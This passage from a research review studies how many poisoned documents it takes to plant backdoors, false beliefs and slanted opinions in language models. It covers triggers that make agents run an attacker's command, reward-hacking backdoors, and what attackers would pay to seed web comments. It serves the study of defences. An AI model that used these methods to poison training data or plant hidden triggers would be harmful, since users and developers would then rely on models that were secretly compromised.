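They did run a simplified test on the Pythia model that switched to German. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 German questions with English answers to teach it the opposite of the unwanted behaviour, much as safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions in general.

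This result may not apply to the gibberish backdoor, which Zhang and colleagues found could survive fine-tuning. But the smallest dose that clearly worked in their experiment was about a million tokens, more than twice the 420,000 tokens in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. Zhang and colleagues also tested a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and it didn't measurably survive even when the poison made up 0.1% of the training data. A backdoor can therefore need a larger dose to survive fine-tuning than to work after pre-training alone, and the dose depends on the behaviour.

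### Harder behaviours

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, tested a more harmful behaviour in a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then gave the models three stages of clean training in following instructions and using a command line. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if the model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

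The 250 poisoned documents had no effect on this behaviour in the finished agents with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The table gives the results of single runs with one of the two kinds of trigger studied.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Data share | Success after all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
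| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack worked on 20.8% of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter one, which trained on 2.5 times as much text. This difference could easily be due to chance rather than dilution. When Hu and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter run with about 500,000 poisoned documents, the success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three seeds. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, three runs with about 500,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens reached at most 9.4%, less than the single run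 with 50,000. The low-dose runs are too noisy to show whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data.

The effect of model size is clearer. At a share of 0.1%, all three models trained on 100 billion tokens, so each saw the same number of poisoned documents. With the more effective kind of trigger, the average success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This supports the idea that larger models learn or retain more from the same poisoned documents.

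The failure of 250 documents is compatible with the gibberish result, because the behaviour and the training both differed. The model had to produce a particular command in new situations and keep doing so after the later training. It isn't possible to tell which requirement made the attack harder. Even at a share of 0.1%, the models rarely produced the command until the later training taught them the format of the agent's task, so a low success rate right after pre-training doesn't mean they had learned nothing.

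Learning a harder behaviour may also depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but with a higher threshold. In fine-tuning experiments on hidden tool use, *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor was learned, but that backdoors commonly succeeded only at about 1,000 examples.

The question remains open for the largest current models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the gibberish result makes such attacks more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data.

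## Does adding clean data weaken poisoned fine-tuning examples?

Adding clean data usually does little to weaken poisoned fine-tuning examples, and in some experiments it makes them far more effective. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pre-training, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data a hundredfold while keeping the model and the poisoned examples the same.

### A hundredfold dilution

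Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant on harmless instructions mixed with harmful requests. Half of the harmful requests contained a trigger and were paired with answers that complied, while the other half had no trigger and were paired with refusals. The researchers then measured how often the model complied with new harmful requests that contained the trigger. This rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed it.

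The result was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, with a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. The datasets had 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in each the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Fifty examples make up 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest. If the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, a backdoor that needed 50 in the smallest dataset would need 5,000 in the largest.

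Suppose again that the number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to *D*ᵇ. Even if it rose from 50 to 90 over this hundredfold range, *b* would be only about 0.13, a much tighter limit than the 0.66 from the pre-training runs at a fixed model size.

The GPT-3.5 Turbo runs used batches of one example and a single pass over the data. In the runs with 50 poisoned examples, adding clean data therefore increased the average gap between them from 20 steps to 2,000, but the model still learned the backdoor. It seems to have forgotten little between one poisoned example and the next.

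Other studies report different thresholds, but these also don't depend on dataset size. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold for its backdoor at about 50 poisoned examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. In *SilentCall*, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the behaviour, even when those examples made up about half of the data. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

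### The logarithm of a logarithm

Souly and colleagues used a computer search to find simple formulas that fit their results. For the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor, with *n* poisoned examples in a dataset of *D* examples, the search gave

success rate = (2/*D*) to the power 0.9ⁿ.

Each additional poisoned example makes the exponent 10% smaller, which moves the success rate closer to 1. Taking logarithms twice gives the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate *s*:

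*n* = (ln ln(*D*/2) − ln ln(1/*s*)) / 0.105.

The dataset size appears only inside a logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Dataset size | Poisoned examples needed, by the formula | Needed if only the share mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 320 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 3,200 |

A hundredfold larger dataset takes about five more poisoned examples. The corresponding formula for Llama 3.1 implies about three more.

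The formula gives lower values than the 50 to 90 examples the model needed, perhaps because the published constants are rounded. Replacing 0.9 with 0.95 would give 65 for the smallest dataset and 76 for the largest. Souly and colleagues also warn that many formulas fit about equally well, and that adding or removing a few data points can change which one the search finds. The results support the claim that the number of examples needed depends very weakly on dataset size, but they don't support this particular formula.

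### Learning rate, order and model size

The learning rate changed the number of poisoned examples needed far more than dilution did. With 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned ones to pass 80% attack success at the highest learning rate Souly and colleagues tried, and 90 at the lowest, which was a sixteenth as high. Wan, Wallace and colleagues had earlier trained a 3-billion-parameter model to misjudge negative texts as positive whenever they contained a certain phrase (*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 29.9%, but it also made the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

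Backdoors in Llama 3.1 worked best when the poisoned examples were spread throughout fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first, later training on clean data gradually removed the backdoor, and its success rate was near zero after 100,000 clean examples. When they all came last, 100 poisoned examples worked well but 20 didn't. Fewer poisoned examples were enough if the model had first trained on 1,000 clean examples instead of 10,000.

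Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this last result. In their pre-training experiments, more clean training beforehand had made no difference. They suspect that clean fine-tuning changes the model's parameters in a way that makes the unwanted behaviour harder to learn. When the learning rate fell steadily during the run, poisoned examples at the end mostly failed to teach the behaviour because the updates had become too small.

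Clean data can weaken a backdoor when it comes in one block before or after the poisoned examples. Shuffling largely avoids this because it nearly always leaves some poisoned examples near the end of training. If 50 poisoned examples are placed at random among 100,000, only about 2,000 examples follow the last one on average.

In early work on model size, Wan and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison in one task, but that their largest model was more resistant in another. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones were generally more susceptible, with Google's Gemma 2 family as the likely exception. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a reliable backdoor took about 23 poisoned examples at 1.5 billion parameters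 and 15 or fewer at 7 billion.

### German answers from lists of numbers

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which diluting poisoned examples with clean data strengthens their effect. They call this *homeopathic learning*, after the claim in homeopathy that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Their main experiment builds on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the trait isn't visible there.

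To make the poisoned examples, the researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer everything in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers. Every request mentioned the name Michael, the trigger. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model continued similar lists without the German instruction, and the requests mentioned other names or none. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on these lists and gave them everyday prompts, such as "Tell me a short story."

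A copy of the model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never answered in German. A copy trained on the same 5,000 plus 100,000 clean examples answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. For a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained on 15,000 poisoned examples, adding clean examples raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%.

The extra training steps in the larger mixture don't explain the result. The control copy, trained for the same number of steps on only the poisoned examples, gave no German answers. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the rate of German answers was at most 4%. The researchers ran these controls only for the largest mixture, so longer training could explain some of the rise at intermediate sizes.

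In another experiment, the dataset stayed at 30,000 examples while the poisoned share varied. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and 0% when all of them were. Going from 30,000 poisoned examples to 9,000 lowers both their number and their share, yet the trait appears, so it doesn't simply become more common as either one rises. The share that produces the most German answers is uncertain, because in a second set of runs the rate at a 30% share was only 36.7% and the peak came at a 35% share.

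Repeating examples worked nearly as well as using new ones. Models trained for ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples answered in German 72% to 77% of the time. Models trained for one pass over ten times as many different examples did so 84% of the time.

### Bird names, reward hacking and handwritten digits

The effect also occurs without hidden signals in lists of numbers. In another experiment, each poisoned example was a request for a bird species that mentioned Michael, answered with an obsolete American bird name from an 1838 book. Earlier research had found that training on such names can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. The clean examples made the same requests but mentioned other people instead of Michael, and the answers were bird names from the same book that are still in use.

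With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of the answers to Michael had a 19th-century character. With 20,000 clean examples added, the rate was 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma 3. A Gemma 3 model trained on a dataset of the same size for the same number of steps, but with only 100 poisoned examples, reached 7.7%. A language model scored the answers leniently. A person checked 220 of the answers it had marked as 19th-century and found a coherent 19th-century character in only 55.5% of them. However, the archaic fragments in the others also appeared only in answers to Michael.

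Clarke and colleagues also tested a harmful trait, *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a stated grading rule. For example, if the grader counts technical keywords, a poisoned example might answer with a definition made almost entirely of them. The trigger was an instruction to care only about passing the grading. All runs used 970 examples and the same number of steps.

When all 970 examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned (harmful or hostile), compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 194 were poisoned and the other 776 were clean, 15.7% were misaligned. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's.

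In the clearest case, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, adding clean data strengthened or weakened the effect of the poisoned examples depending on which digits were added. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. This rate rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, and fell to 6.2% when they instead added 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

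All these runs had 1,500 steps, so the network trained on each poisoned image about 38 times without the added images and about 8 times with them. Yet the effect was six times as strong with the added images.

This may be because the network trained without the clean images had learned to classify the digits 0 to 4 as 7, so it had little need to use the patch. It classified 83.5% of these digits as 7 even when they had no patch.

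### The minimum number of poisoned examples

Clean data can't replace poisoned examples altogether. With 100,000 clean lists of numbers, Qwen3-8B gave these results at the end of training:

| Poisoned examples | Data share | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 18.0% |
| 650 | 0.6% | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% |

The minimum depends on batch size. The runs in the table used batches of 128. When Clarke and colleagues trained on 500 poisoned examples in batches of 16, 32 or 64, the trait never appeared, even though smaller batches meant more steps. It appeared in one of three runs with batches of 128 and in all three with batches of 256, though only faintly in one. A batch of about 200 would contain one poisoned example on average.

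When the number of poisoned examples is near the minimum, adding clean data weakens their effect. With 500 poisoned examples, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean examples, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the rate stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples.

Poisoning can work without a poisoned example in every batch. Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 Turbo runs used a batch size of one, and in the largest dataset fewer than one batch in a thousand was poisoned. Their poisoned examples showed the unwanted behaviour openly, whereas a list of numbers carries only a weak signal of it, which noise from other examples may obscure more easily.

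### A regression model

In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always appears with the number task, so either could predict the trait. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns to associate the trait with the task. The task shapes the whole text, while the trigger is a single name, so associating the trait with the task requires a smaller change to the model. Everyday questions don't involve the task, so the trait doesn't show. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which makes the name the better predictor.

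They express this as a *ridge regression*, a method that fits data while penalizing large coefficients. Let *T* be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and *G* the part it attributes to the trigger, with the full trait equal to 1. With *P* poisoned and *K* clean examples, training minimizes, apart from noise,

*P*(1 − *T* − *G*)² + *qKT*² + *aT*² + *cG*².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where *T* and *G* should add up to 1. The second is the error on the clean examples, where *T* should be 0. The number *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated text to 1 for the same task. The last two terms penalize changes to the model, and *a* is much smaller than *c* because linking the trait to the task requires a smaller change.

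At the minimum, *P*(1 − *T* − *G*), (*a* + *qK*)*T* and *cG* are all equal. Solving for *G* gives

*G* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qK*)).

Everyday questions contain the trigger but not the task, so *G* is the fraction of the trait that they bring out. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the equation with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples, these values give the following fractions:

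| Clean examples | Same task (*q* = 1) | Loosely similar (*q* = 0.1) | Unrelated (*q* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 9% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 37% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 69% | 3% |

The equation reproduces the main patterns, but its values of *G* are not predicted rates of German answers, since a model might need a fairly large *G* before it switches language at all. *G* can't exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*P*), however much clean data there is. This limit is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples and 21% for 400, so a minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary. In a dataset of fixed size, *G* peaks at an intermediate share. A peak at 30% to 35%, as in the German experiment, would correspond to a *q* of about 0.2 to 0.3.

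The equation also predicts that unrelated clean data won't strengthen the effect of the poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists of numbers with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. When they replaced half of the lists, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the replacement answers. In the reward-hacking experiment, though, general instructions slightly raised the rate of misaligned answers, from 6.7% to 9.7%.

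Measurements of the model's internal activity also fit the explanation. The researchers found the direction in which this activity moves when the model is told to speak German. In a copy trained only on 100,000 poisoned examples, activity shifted slightly in that direction for every name, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for the others. In a copy trained on a mixture, it shifted by 600 units for Michael and hardly at all for the others.

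The equation also wrongly predicts that poisoned examples alone never work, however many there are. Gemma 3 learned to answer Michael in German from poisoned examples alone once it had at least 50,000 of them, and with 200,000 it did so 100% of the time. The regression model also leaves out batches and the optimizer, but in the same experiment the trait never appeared when the researchers used plain gradient descent (SGD) instead of a variant of Adam. They describe the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

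### Contrast as a third variable

Clarke and colleagues also compared poisoned data with and without a trigger, at the same count and share. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice. Without a trigger or clean data, 19% to 25% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instructions reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%, so dilution worked as a defence here.

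The researchers then put a trigger on the 1,500 poisoned examples and added the same amount of clean data. The share of misaligned answers was again low without the trigger, but rose to 49% to 54% with it. Part of this effect may come from the trigger's wording, which described the model as malicious. But a meaningless tag also worked, producing misaligned answers 39% to 44% of the time after training on 6,000 poisoned examples.

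*Contrast* therefore matters as well as count and share. Contrast is how clearly the rest of the data separates the trigger from everything else in the poisoned examples. It can confine a behaviour to its trigger, as it did with the financial advice, or produce a behaviour that the poison alone doesn't. *SilentCall* also found the confining effect. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the models that had learned the behaviour also showed it without the trigger.

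Contrast may also explain why Souly and colleagues did not see dilution strengthen the poison's effect. Their Llama 3.1 datasets always contained as many refused requests without the trigger as poisoned ones, so the contrast was present before they added more data, and the added data was mostly unrelated to the poison. Pre-training data probably also provides contrast, since it contains plenty of ordinary text that resembles the poisoned documents but lacks the trigger. However, Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, mostly on two fairly small language models.

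## Which effects of bad data grow with its share?

Besides planting backdoors, bad data can change a model's ordinary output by teaching it falsehoods or slanted opinions, or by making it worse at predicting text in general. Good data on the same inputs counteracts these effects, so the share of bad data can matter more directly than it does for backdoors.

### False answers alongside true ones

Suppose a question comes up many times in training, and a fraction *s* of the answers are false. If the model gives the false answer a probability *q*, its average loss on the answer is

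−*s* log *q* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* = *s*. Training on average loss therefore pushes the model to repeat a falsehood as often as its data does. The share that counts is the one among texts that answer the question, and text on other subjects doesn't change it.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with small models and 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models gave the correct solution 43.5% to 48.8% of the probability, close to the 50% that the formula predicts. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0%. Random errors are harder to predict from the problem, so a model may partly filter them out. The correct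 solution also came out slightly ahead, at 55.6%, with another consistent rule that corrupted only the first step of a calculation.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the training of models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements of the same 52 facts, and varied the share that were false. The models gave false answers 5% to 9% of the time when a tenth of the statements were false, and 27% to 33% of the time when half were. Typically, another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. Among the remaining answers, roughly 7% to 14% were false in the first case and 36% to 51% in the second, close to the shares in the data.

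These runs were all the same length, so the number of false statements rose with their share. The number matters too. In runs where every statement was false from the start, the models' preferences visibly shifted only after about 1,000 training steps.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The researchers then used a simple program to pick each country's capital from eight cities, based only on a model's yes-or-no answers. The program picked the false capital 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

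They also trained a model on 100 passages based on real Facebook posts, which exaggerated the number of arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. Across three runs, the models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The experiment tested only one number of passages in a fixed amount of text, so it can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of their share.

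### Planted opinions

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether an attacker could slant a model's opinions by posting comments on many websites. They wrote short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models from scratch on web text in which 40 such exchanges, repeated many times, made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

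The test used 20 exchanges that the models hadn't trained on, and measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the text favouring the planted name than to the same text with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted comments did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the comments added to this rate, averaged over the three pairs of names.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
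|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 10.4 billion | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The shift grew much more slowly than the share. Raising the share a hundredfold made the shift about six times as large in the smallest model and less than twice as large in the largest.

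Every model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so each column of the table keeps the share constant while the exposure count grows 20-fold from top to bottom. Graf and colleagues describe the shift as roughly stable across model sizes, particularly at the higher rates. At 0.1%, it stayed between 18.6 and 20.7 points, as it would if the effect depended on share. But at 0.001%, it nearly quadrupled over the same range, so the stability at 0.1% may just mean that the effect had reached its ceiling of about 20 points.

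Some of the models trained on nearly the same number of planted tokens at very different shares, so we can also compare them at an equal count:

| Planted tokens | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 270,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| about 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| about 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
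| about 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

The larger models had a tenth of the share, but their average shift was only slightly smaller (14.7 points versus 16.1). Lowering the share from 0.01% to 0.001% within one model size, which also cuts the count to a tenth, reduced the shift by 6.5 to 11.3 points. So the count predicts these results better than the share does.

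This still doesn't establish a count rule, because the larger models may have learned more from each comment, as in other experiments where data grows with model size. A dilution test could settle this, for example by retraining the 65-million-parameter model with the same 260,000 planted tokens in 26 billion tokens of text instead of 2.6 billion.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, removed much of the effect. At a share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. After tuning, the share hardly mattered in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, where the remaining shifts were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points from the lowest share to the highest. Larger models had instead kept more of the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in AI agents, so whether larger models keep more or less seems to depend on the behaviour.

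The comments in these runs were formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognize. Versions without labels worked almost as well before instruction tuning, adding 17.4 to 19.6 points at a share of 0.1%. After tuning, they had essentially no effect in the two largest models.

An attacker trying to change a model's opinions would have to post far more comments if the effect depends on their share of the training data rather than their number. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to post on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of getting a comment into the training data, since most pages don't allow comments and filters remove many of the rest. At that rate, placing 250 comments would take about 190,000 attempts. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so making up 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take about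 3 million comments and more than 2 billion attempts.

### Damage to general quality

Halder and colleagues measured the effect of poison on how well models predict ordinary text. The models had 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 8.7 billion to 39.9 billion tokens. The poison, a trigger followed by either gibberish or French, resembled that of the backdoor experiments, but the poison rates were higher than in most backdoor studies.

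They expressed the damage on clean text relative to a clean model of the same size at the same point in training:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

If poisoning raises perplexity from 20 to 20.4, for example, Δ is 2%. The results roughly followed the power law Δ ≈ *C*εᵃ, where ε is the poison rate. Doubling the rate doubles Δ if the exponent *a* is 1, and quadruples it if *a* is 2.

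Both *C* and *a* changed during training, and both were higher in larger models at the end of the planned training. The poison rate stays constant within a run, so the share alone can't determine the damage. But these changes don't show that the count determines it, because the learning rate and the model's general ability also change during a run.

### Why a square law would be expected

The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which is surprising because a smooth theory predicts an exponent of 2. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ. Its loss is θ² on clean data and (θ − 1)² on poisoned data, so the best value is 0 for clean data and 1 for poison. With a poison rate of ε, training minimizes

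(1 − ε)θ² + ε(θ − 1)²,

which is lowest at θ = ε. The loss on clean data is then ε². A poison rate of 1% adds 0.0001 to it, and a rate of 2% adds 0.0004.

The same reasoning applies to many parameters. The loss is at a minimum at the clean optimum, so a small movement in any direction barely raises it. A little poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to ε, and the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth theory of this kind allows only whole-number powers of ε, usually starting with the square.

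Others have used smooth formulas for damaged data. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) defines the quality of a dataset as 1 minus the share of corrupted tokens, so a dataset with 10% corrupted tokens has a quality of 0.9 whatever its size. This definition is convenient, but it leaves out how much clean data the model has for correcting each error.

### A model that depends on data per parameter

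Halder and colleagues propose a simplified model of learning in which the amount of clean data does matter. The learner has to estimate *P* separate numbers, called dimensions, from *D* examples, each about one randomly chosen dimension. Clean examples vary greatly in strength, and a few rare ones carry much of the information. The chance that a clean example's strength exceeds *t* is 1/*t^q*, with *q* > 1.

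The learner caps the influence of any one example. A low cap distorts learning from the strongest clean examples, while a high cap lets poisoned examples do more harm. The best cap balances these two effects and depends on the poison rate, which makes a fractional exponent possible.

On average, each dimension receives

ε × *D*/*P*

poisoned examples. This is the poison's share multiplied by the amount of data per dimension. Since ε*D* is the number of poisoned examples, it also equals the exposure count divided by *P*.

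With a million dimensions, a poison rate of 0.1% and a million examples, 1,000 examples are poisoned, so about one dimension in 1,000 receives any poison. Each of those dimensions has on average only one clean example to offset the poison, so its estimate can be badly wrong. With 100 billion examples at the same poison rate, each dimension receives about 100 poisoned examples and 99,900 clean ones, so every estimate is only slightly wrong.

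How fast the damage grows with the poison rate ε depends on how much data there is per dimension. When that data is limited and poison is very rare, a higher rate mainly affects more dimensions, and with the best cap the damage grows as ε to the power *q*/(*q* + 2). When data is ample, a higher rate shifts every estimate further, and the exponent is 2 − 2/*q*. If *q* is 2, the exponents are ½ and 1, so cutting the poison rate to a hundredth reduces the damage tenfold when data is limited and a hundredfold when it is ample. Simulations of the simplified model matched both exponents and showed a gradual change from one to the other.

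The formulas also imply that, in this model, a fixed number of poisoned examples would do less harm to general quality as the corpus grew. Suppose a dimension has one poisoned example, and its clean examples increase from 100 to 1,000 while the cap stays the same. The poison then shifts the estimate about a tenth as far, which cuts the squared error to about a hundredth.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts like the cap, because training learns some directions in parameter space quickly and others very slowly. They present this as a plausible mechanism, and it depends on several assumptions they haven't tested. They did check one assumption, about the number of slow directions, but only in a single model with 168 million parameters.

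Halder and colleagues also warn that the measured power law may not hold at very low poison rates, where the exponent could change as it does in the simplified model. It would therefore be risky to extrapolate the law to Souly and colleagues' largest run, in which 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. They also did not test dilution directly, which would require a clean model for comparison at every corpus size.

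## Can the count results and the share results both be right?

Both sets of results can be right, because the experiments differ in how long the models trained, what they learned from the planted text, and whether the model grew along with the data. The sharpest conflict is between the results of Wei and colleagues and those of Souly and colleagues. Both teams put a fixed set of texts into corpora of different sizes. Wei's models memorized the texts less well in the larger corpus, while Souly's backdoor worked about equally well at every size.

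Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, come closest to a published reconciliation, since they found both patterns in one study. They inserted benchmark questions with their answers into web text, up to 144 times each. They then compared the models' accuracy on those questions with their accuracy on questions they had held back. These are the main dilution results at a fixed model size:

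| Study | Parameters | Training data | Planted pattern | Effect of adding data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 1 billion and 8 billion | 100 to 500 billion tokens | passages, biographies, test questions | weaker memorization |
| Gu and colleagues | 70 million | 16 to 64 billion tokens | 320,000 biographies | recall falls from 87% to 0.5% |
| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million | 5 to 37 billion tokens | test questions, 12 copies each | accuracy gain falls from 18 points to none detectable |
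| Souly and colleagues | 600 million | 6 to 24 billion tokens | gibberish backdoor | no clear change |
| Souly and colleagues | 2 billion | 20 to 80 billion tokens | gibberish backdoor | no clear change |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | 8 billion | 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples | backdoor for harmful requests | hardly any change |

Forgetting, interference from other text, growth in model size and limited capacity could each explain part of the difference.

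### Gain and decay

Suppose each exposure adds an amount *a* to the strength of a memory, which then decays at a rate λ per step. If a pattern comes up *f* times per step, the gap between exposures is *g* = 1/*f* steps. Just after the *n*th exposure, the latest gain is still *a*, the one before has shrunk to *a*e^(−λ*g*), and so on. The sum is

strength = *a*(1 − e^(−λ*gn*)) / (1 − e^(−λ*g*)).

The memory's *lifetime* is 1/λ, the time in which a gain shrinks to 37% of its original size. If the whole run is much shorter than the lifetime, hardly anything fades, so the strength is about *a* × *n* and depends on the count. If the run is much longer, only fairly recent exposures still matter, so the strength is about *a* × *f*/λ and depends on the share.

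With a lifetime of 10,000 steps, the formula gives these strengths in units of *a*:

| Length of run (steps) | 250 exposures in total | One exposure every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 238 | 48 |
| 5,000 | 197 | 197 |
| 10,000 | 158 | 316 |
| 20,000 | 109 | 433 |
| 100,000 | 25 | 500 |
| 200,000 | 13 | 500 |

Spreading the 250 exposures over 5,000 steps instead of 1,000 reduces the strength by only 17%, but spreading them over 200,000 steps instead of 100,000 halves it. When the share is held constant, a longer run increases the strength at first and then makes no difference.

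Gao and colleagues' theory has the same two regimes, but they don't apply it to the dispute over poisoning and memorization. Their experiments also give a reason not to take such formulas too literally. For slow decay, the formula implies that the frequency a pattern needs to survive rises in proportion to the decay rate, but in their small network it rose with roughly the cube of that rate.

To apply the model to real training runs, we need to know how long memories last. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a 100-million-parameter model by comparing its loss on text from earlier in the run with its loss on new text. The advantage for the earlier text peaked about 0.15 billion tokens after the model trained on it and was mostly gone after 1 to 5 billion tokens. The curve looked the same whether the model had trained on 20 billion tokens or 500 billion.

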